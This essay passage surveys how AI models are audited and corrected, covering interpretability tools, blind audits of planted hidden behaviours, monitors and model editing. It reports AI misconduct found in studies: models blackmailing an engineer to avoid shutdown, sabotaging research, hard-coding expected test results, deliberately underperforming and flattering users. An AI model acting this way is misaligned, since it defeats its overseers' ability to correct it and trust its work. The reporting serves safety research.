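People may also review much less than they approve. *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (2026) describes a language model that assessed the links between an ontology of software languages and Wikipedia. A person reviewed and approved every replacement the model proposed. For entries without a link, the person looked at the first ten proposals and then approved the whole batch. Nobody reviewed the links that the model classified as already correct. The project ran 1,117 automatically written queries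 and updates. A wrong link to Wikipedia does little harm, but the same procedure would be risky for a list of drug interactions.

Formal checks can catch some of a model's mistakes before a person sees them. Feng and colleagues had language models write definitions for new terms in the Disease Ontology and Uberon. A model then turned each definition into formal relationships, and a program looked up every concept they mentioned. If any were missing, the model tried again with a description of the problem. Once all were found, a reasoner tested whether the new statements made any concept impossible to satisfy. One draft closely matched the expert's definition but named the pterygoid bone instead of the sphenoid bone, a difference that a score based on shared words would barely reflect.

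The repeated attempts made the models much better at using concepts that existed in the ontology, but helped much less with repairing logical contradictions. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may do better. A stronger model would still not solve the problem of the missing statement 4. Only 26 terms in the Disease Ontology have strong constraints, so a reasoner has almost nothing that could contradict a false definition.

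The ontology can also be the side that is wrong. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested ontologies as automatic checkers of language models that answer questions from databases. They illustrate the possible outcomes with an ontology in which only people have birth dates, no city is a person, and nobody has declared the property "population":

| Question | The model's query asks for | Result of the check |
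|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Catches the mistake |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flags a correct query |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Misses the mistake |

The third query passes because people do have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, but it answers a different question. In the main experiment, on the protein database UniProt, the ontology written by the database's experts wrongly flagged more correct answers than either the one a program had derived from the data or the one a language model had written from a summary of the data with the names disguised. On answers that language models had actually given, the experts' ontology was only marginally more precise than flagging answers at random. A developer who made the model revise every flagged answer would risk turning correct answers into wrong ones.

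## Whether looking inside learned models finds their errors

When SNOMED CT misclassifies a disease, its editors can find the statements responsible, and each one has an exact meaning. A learned model contains no such statements. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted gradually and nobody chose individually. It is therefore debatable whether experience with rule bases and ontologies can guide the auditing of learned models.

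### Does the old experience apply?

Expert systems and learned models both have many interacting parts. A new rule in XCON could disable a correct one, and a change to a network's weights can affect answers on unrelated subjects. Neither kind of system comes with a full specification, which would have to list what MYCIN should prescribe for every patient or what a chatbot should reply to every message. Anyone looking for mistakes in either kind needs reference answers, which are hard to get when experts disagree, as the judges of MYCIN's prescriptions did.

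Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network's abilities come from training rather than design, and that developers mostly do not understand the mechanisms behind them. A physician could criticise one of MYCIN's rules because another physician had written it in medical terms. Nobody wrote the parts of a network, and they need not match any human concept, so reading them may be harder than reading rules was.

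It is unclear how much harder learned models are to interpret. A neuron, the smallest working part of a network, produces a number that rises or falls with the input. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, helped run a 2023 project that could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its output, and Cammarata now estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Some jobs look odd until one sees how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

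Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. If it is right, the parts of a network may be about as readable as MYCIN's rules, which would remove much of the objection to applying the experience with expert systems to learned models. That experience gives little reason to expect that readable parts are enough, because Clancey found that readable rules left out most of what a person needs to judge them.

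Auditors of learned models also have advantages that the builders of expert systems lacked. The largest test set in the GIBUS study had 38 cases, while a language model can answer hundreds of thousands of prompts. People could copy and alter a rule base, as they can a learned model, but they usually needed an expert to judge each answer. Now another model can read the answers, pick out the odd ones and design further tests.

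If the experience with expert systems applies to learned models, labelling a network's components should not by itself reveal its errors, and methods that start from particular cases should find more of them. This prediction would be wrong if auditors who can see labelled components regularly find errors that other auditors miss.

### How researchers read a network

A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers determine the answer, but a person can't interpret them just by looking at them.

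A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *a* is the activation, each *d* is a fixed pattern in the dictionary, and each *f* is that pattern's strength, which is nearly always zero. To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common. If the passages all concern bills before a parliament, the label might be "legislation".

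Other tools translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

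The description therefore has to contain information about the activation, but training does not directly reward it for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training.

MYCIN's engine ran the rules themselves, so a physician who understood a rule knew what it would conclude when its conditions held. A feature's label is only somebody's description of a component, and the component works the same way even if the description is wrong.

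Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

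### Blind audits of planted flaws

The most direct test of the prediction is to plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench*, on a far larger scale than any study of planted faults in rule bases. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

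Some copies learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. The researchers then trained each copy to be less likely to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a tougher method. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of further training, they had 56 models.

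The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know what the researchers had planted. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and it usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, which came to 896 audits per set.

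| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers that begin with words the auditor supplies* | 51.6% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place* | 53.2% |
| Plain text that the model continues* | 58.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

*With a helper model that wrote many varied prompts.

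The three best tools all ran the model on many inputs and showed the auditor the outputs. Without the helper, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, because the auditor seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

The five tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. After the milder further training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the tougher training, they lowered the success rate on both, by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points respectively.

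The tool meant to make models more honest did the most harm. Researchers had calculated a pattern by comparing honest and dishonest answers, and the tool added this pattern to the model's activations. The altered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating these.

These results favour methods tied to cases, but part of the advantage probably comes from how the researchers planted the flaws. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents about their own flaws. These models may simply write more such documents when asked to continue a text. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the auditor do worse.

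Giving the auditor more cases did not always help either. With the summaries of earlier conversations, it found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. It relied on what the summaries mentioned and explored less on its own.

In one audit, researchers had trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its program. A sparse autoencoder found a feature whose label mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The label was accurate and highly relevant, but it described only the type of problem, not how the model responded to it. Auditors who saw the label asked general questions about puzzles and code, and they missed the cheating.

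A label can still suggest where to look. Another model was biased against AI regulation, but the bias appeared only when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 audits of one version of this model. With a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to regulation and AI governance, it found the bias in 8 of 16, though it still had to ask about actual laws before the bias became visible. It succeeded in 14 audits with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the case-based tools.

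A stronger auditor might make better use of labels, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as auditors improve. Every model in their study had a planted flaw, so the success rates do not show how often an auditor would report a serious flaw in a sound model.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that models make of their own accord. Their program, CHIVE, works as follows:

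1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. That model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a short piece of code with a function for choosing random numbers. The function multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded down and added its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returned a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

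CHIVE starts from a wrong answer, as TEIRESIAS did, but it changes the case instead of tracing the rules, so it does not need a readable account of the steps between the case and the answer. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools could help predict the results of these experiments. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. Renaming Gemma's inputs, for example, moved the rate by 83 points. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times.

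None of the three tools made the predictions more accurate for either model studied, and this held for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success. The result is more convincing because some of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative finding.

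The tools' output almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour in question. But the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In Gemma's case, a reader might see "maximum", "minimum" and "range of values" in a list of active concepts, but would still have to guess that the names had caused the arithmetic mistake. Clancey's tutor had a similar problem with MYCIN's rules, because they did not record which condition was the actual evidence.

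This helps explain why internal tools do better on planted flaws than on ordinary mistakes. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, the word may appear among the model's active concepts even though no one has mentioned it, and an auditor can see that it doesn't belong. An ordinary mistake often depends on something already in the prompt, so nothing in the tool's output looks out of place.

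The predictors could read a network's activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. This excluded some of the most useful ways of studying a network's internals. The researchers also kept mainly behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, which an auditor can investigate by editing the prompt, with little need for internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues see the failure as a bad sign for harder questions that no experiment can settle, though it does not prove that the tools are useless there.

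Auditors can also ask a model about its behaviour instead of reading its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The models improved considerably, to about the level of a stronger model that read the same conversations. But when the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The models seemed to have learned about their behaviour as an outsider would, without special knowledge of their own workings.

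Training models to explain their behaviour in ordinary sentences worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour on new cases but misled strong ones, because the specific claims in the explanations were often wrong. Compton and Jansen had raised a similar doubt about human experts' explanations.

### Where looking inside has helped

Case-based methods find an error only if one of the test cases triggers it. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 50,000 random prompts has about a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a blind audit by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify those deliberately underperforming. Auditors therefore have good reason to want evidence that does not depend on finding the right prompt.

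Some of the results contradict the prediction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the natural-language autoencoder did better than those without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the data that had produced the misalignment.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons also help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original version. This method is powerful when a suitable original exists, as it did for the GIBUS researchers, who compared each faulty copy of the rule base with the working one. The method helps less with a fault that was already in the original.

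In both studies, somebody had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model, so they do not conflict with CHIVE's negative result on natural mistakes. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a more serious challenge to that result, because nobody had planted the behaviour it found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool revealed conversations in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. They supported their interpretation with other methods but had no reference answer to compare it with.

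They also used the tool to investigate why a model had answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers untranslated. Editing the prompt could have shown which prompts triggered the Russian answers, but the fault was in the training data. Similarly, several of the failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital had causes outside the rule that stopped working.

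Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary for such discoveries. They described this problem and three others from the same paper to Claude Opus without mentioning the causes, and in every case Opus could guess the cause that the tool had suggested. The test may have been easier than a real investigation, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. A list of guesses is also less useful than knowing which guess is right. But in CHIVE's tests, the tools did not help to pick out the right explanation.

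On present evidence, the prediction holds fairly well for ordinary mistakes caused by something in the prompt. It holds less well for planted behaviours, where internal tools sometimes give a useful lead. It is still uncertain for questions with no reference answer.

### From complete accounts to monitors

The largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain entire networks. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has been difficult and that translating internal activity into text is proving more practical. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind,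 from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems on which the team can measure progress.

One of Lindsey's reasons is the growing need to investigate particular incidents, such as cases where models attacked real computer systems. Investigators start with a known failure and work back to what in the situation caused it.

Another reason to keep studying models' internals is that people may catch fewer problems by reading models' answers and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If that continues, what a model writes will be a less complete record of how it reached its answer.

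The teams' change in research priorities doesn't measure how well looking inside models finds errors, and they may have changed course mainly because the safety problems became urgent. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than most researchers had supposed. But even if every component were labelled, auditors would still have to decide which ones were doing something wrong.

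Anthropic now builds monitors for deployed models using tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. When harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false warnings than correct ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. A person or another system then has to examine each flagged conversation.

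Labelled examples also help with monitoring. Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by what activated them and what they contributed to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled as harmful or harmless.

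### A proof that nobody had to read

People can completely trust a mathematical proof that is huge and unreadable if a computer has checked it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood it.

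They could do this because the statement to prove was short and mathematicians already agreed on it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It says that if ζ(*s*) = 0, then *s* either is a negative even integer or has real part ½. A formal version was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined that version, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof.

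The remaining work was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

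In the terms used for expert systems, people validated one short statement and computers verified everything else. That division of labour was not possible for MYCIN, because an exact statement of what it should prescribe for every patient would have been about as long as its rule base and just as open to dispute. A general-purpose chatbot would need a far longer statement.

People may not need to audit a learned model when they can state exactly what they want from it. Claude contributed to the proof, and people established that the proof was correct by checking what Claude had produced, without having to examine its activations. A physician who asks the same model for advice about a patient has no such statement to check the answer against, and has to rely on medical knowledge, the model's record in similar cases, or both.

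## Whether corrections to learned models stay contained

Developers can correct a language model's wrong answer by editing a fact directly in its weights or by training it further on better examples, since it has no rule to rewrite. They can also put the correction in the model's prompt without changing the weights, either as a standing instruction or as a document that software looks up for each question.

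Repairs to XCON could change more than intended. A correction to a learned model can also change too little, fixing the answer to one question but leaving the same mistake in answers to related questions.

### How to edit one fact

ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the best-known methods for editing facts in a model's weights. Suppose a model names Alma Berg as president of Norland, an invented country, but Carl Dahl has just taken office. The method works as follows:

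1. Researchers run the model on "The president of Norland is" and save its activations. They run it again with random noise added to the words for the office, so that it no longer answers "Berg". They then restore the saved activations one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. These are usually in the middle layers, at the last word of the phrase "president of Norland".
2. In the chosen layer, a matrix of weights *W* turns an input pattern, the key, into an output pattern, the value. The program records the key *k*₁ that the phrase produces.
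3. The program searches for a value *v*₁ that would make the model answer "Carl Dahl".
4. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ now produces *v*₁, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is *W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)*u*ᵀ/(*u*ᵀ*k*₁), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*₁ and *C* summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁. For any other key *k*, the output changes by (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) times *u*ᵀ*k*/(*u*ᵀ*k*₁).

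That fraction determines how far the edit spreads at this layer. If it is 0 for a phrase, the output for that phrase does not change. If it is 0.3 for "the prime minister of Norland", that phrase receives 30% of the change, and the model may start naming Dahl as prime minister too. *W* has no separate entry for each fact, so nobody can prevent this by editing the right entry.

### What else should change

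Early tests of editing methods checked the edited fact, rewordings of it, and some unrelated facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that a new fact also has consequences, which they called ripple effects. They proposed six kinds of test, which would look like this for Norland:

| Question | Before | After | Kind of test |
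|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Norland's head of state? | Berg | Dahl | Another name for the same office |
| Who is the president's spouse? | Berg's husband | Dahl's wife | A fact about the new president |
| Who leads the army, which the president commands? | Berg | Dahl | A fact that depends on the office |
| Who was the president's predecessor? | Falk | Berg | Logical consequence |
| Where does Dahl, until now an ambassador, live? | Canada | Norland | Logical consequence |
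| Is Falk a former president? | Yes | Yes | Older entries in a list survive |
| In which city is the president's office? | Northaven | Northaven | Other facts about the office survive |

Cohen's team tested three editing methods on five models, using a collection of 5,000 edits. The methods could change the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the six kinds of test. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Many of the edits were deliberately false, such as moving France's capital to London, so the experiment measured how well a model incorporates a change, not how often developers can correct real mistakes.

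In an ontology, a reasoner would infer the president's spouse from whoever held the office. A language model may have learned "the president's husband" as a separate fact, which an edit to the office does not change. A question about where Dahl lives does not mention the office, so it produces quite a different key.

Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which may not match the relationships people see between the facts. So an editor cannot list the facts at risk just by thinking about Norland. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

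### Edits under realistic use

Even the edited fact is less secure than the early results suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions and used six methods to correct the ones that a model had got wrong. For Llama-2-7b-chat, they scored the corrected answers both in the way earlier researchers had and in a way closer to normal use:

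| Method | How it works | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Further training on the new fact | 100% | 61% |
| ROME | Edits one matrix | 96% | 59% |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to many facts at once | 93% | 55% |
| MEND | A second network predicts the edit | 94% | 33% |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 100% | 22% |
| GRACE | Adds a separate memory | 98% | 1% |

The usual test of an edited model gave it information about the correct answer that no user could supply. For the question of whom the photographer Grete Stern married, the correct answer was Horacio Coppola. If the model began with the wrong first name, the tester replaced it with "Horacio" before the model chose the next word. The tester also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid the false statements that models edited with GRACE or WISE often added after the right answer.

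Rewording the question lowered the scores again. ROME's fell from 59% to 41% on the realistic test.

A single edit had only minor effects on unrelated answers, but the damage accumulated. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence, the average success rate fell to about 10%. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports that it is not uncommon for edited models to "collapse", failing at other tasks too. Pathologists, by contrast, could keep adding ripple-down rules for years.

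Yang's team used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Larger models may tolerate more edits, but a developer who had to correct thousands of facts would need evidence that they do before relying on any of these methods.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Many mistakes involve more than a single wrong fact. In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this with further training. It attributes the behaviour largely to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas the model in the blackmail test could use tools and act on its own.

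The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas that resembled the tests and in which the model always behaved well. They then tried variants and measured how often the model misbehaved on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
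| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers obtained the examples with reasoning by temporarily instructing the model to think carefully about rules, honesty and its own uncertainty. They removed those instructions before training on its answers. In the last row, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the training looked quite unlike the tests.

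Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues consider the narrow repair risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it. A rule added through TEIRESIAS could hide an existing faulty rule in the same way.

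The result also recalls Clancey's argument that a rule needs its rationale. In training, however, the reasons affect how the model itself behaves in new situations, and the maintainer has no record of which reason the model used.

The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without that step and 1% with it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test.

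### How far training carries over

OpenAI had less success with a related idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, and a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the wrong one. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the two copies behaved about equally well on realistic chat and agent tests. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better.

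OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so including reasons is evidently not enough. Anthropic's documents described the character its developers wanted Claude itself to have, which may matter more than including reasons. The two companies also used different models and trained them differently afterwards, and neither tested the other's documents.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the paper's findings, because Kutasov's team reported which of many attempts had worked best, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

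In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best corrections also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved general ability. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, which a developer who has just discovered a new kind of misbehaviour does not have.

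Training on blackmail may change a model's behaviour too narrowly, but training can also change much more than anyone intended. *Emergent Misalignment* describes a model that was trained to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved, in conversations unrelated to code.

The same correction can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An engineer adding a rule to XCON could at least read the existing rules.

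### Instruction files as new rule bases

Putting a correction in the prompt avoids some of these problems. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, giving the model the new fact in its prompt produced better scores than any of the three methods that changed weights. The developer can also undo the correction just by deleting the text.

Many programmers now keep a file of instructions for AI agents that write code, because the agents start each session without any memory of the project. The file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, might describe what each folder contains, how to run the tests and which parts of the program must not use each other. People write these files by hand and can read every line, as with MYCIN's rules.

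Developers change these files mainly by adding to them. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of the files and found that developers had changed 59–67% more than once, depending on the agent. A typical Claude Code file has 485 words, and the median update added 57. The median deletion was under 15 words for every agent. In a sample of 100 updates, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 deleted some.

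*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed such rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding another prohibition. GARVAN-ES1 grew the same way. The paper also cites a study in which 74% of instructions gave no reason, so a later maintainer may not know whether an old prohibition is still needed.

Ghimire and Damian also compared the files with the code in 3,346 projects and found that the files usually gave correct locations. About 2.2% of their references to files and folders were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the project descriptions written for people. When moving code made references out of date, developers fixed 61% of them, mostly in the same update.

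Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 such rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. For example, a file might forbid an old date library because the team is replacing it, even though forty source files still use it. An agent would then see code that contradicts the rule, because the rule describes what the team reasonably wants and not the current code.

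Instructions can also conflict. One line might require an agent to run every test before saving its work, while another forbids any command that takes over ten minutes. If the tests take twenty minutes, the agent cannot obey both. Unlike an expert system's engine, a language model has no fixed policy for such conflicts, and its choice may vary with the wording or the rest of the conversation. A rule engine also applies its rules consistently throughout a session, but Ghimire and Damian cite evidence that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

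A longer file is not necessarily more useful. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files did not generally help agents complete more tasks but raised the cost by over 20%. In another study it cites, researchers used the same model through 35 releases of the software around it. Tokens used per task rose by over 70%, with no significant gain in the share of problems solved.

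### Testing again after each change

Further training can change a model's answer to any prompt, and it has no equivalent of the stored cases used to check changes to ripple-down rules. Developers therefore have to do regression testing, which means rerunning a large set of tests after each change. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) does this for edited models by combining tests of the new facts with tests of general language ability.

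These test sets can be far larger than any used on a rule base, but they can still miss rare failures. If a correction causes a new failure on a fraction *q* of prompts, the chance that none of *n* random prompts reveals it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So if 100,000 prompts reveal no new failures, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. A model that answers 10 million prompts a day could still produce up to 300 new failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that there is a way to recognize wrong answers.

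A test also loses much of its value once developers train on it, as the blackmail tests showed. Anthropic's process now includes a test unlike any of the training. According to Kutasov's team, researchers first form a hypothesis about the cause of a problem and check it with experiments. They then look for a solution that improves results on the separate test, apply it to a large training run and watch for unexpected effects.

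Some instructions for coding agents can be checked more exactly. Ghimire and Damian turned each of their 184 rules into a program that checks the code for forbidden connections. A team could run such a program when it writes a rule, to find existing code that breaks it, and again after every update. An instruction to keep the code simple can't be checked this way, so somebody still has to read what the agent wrote.
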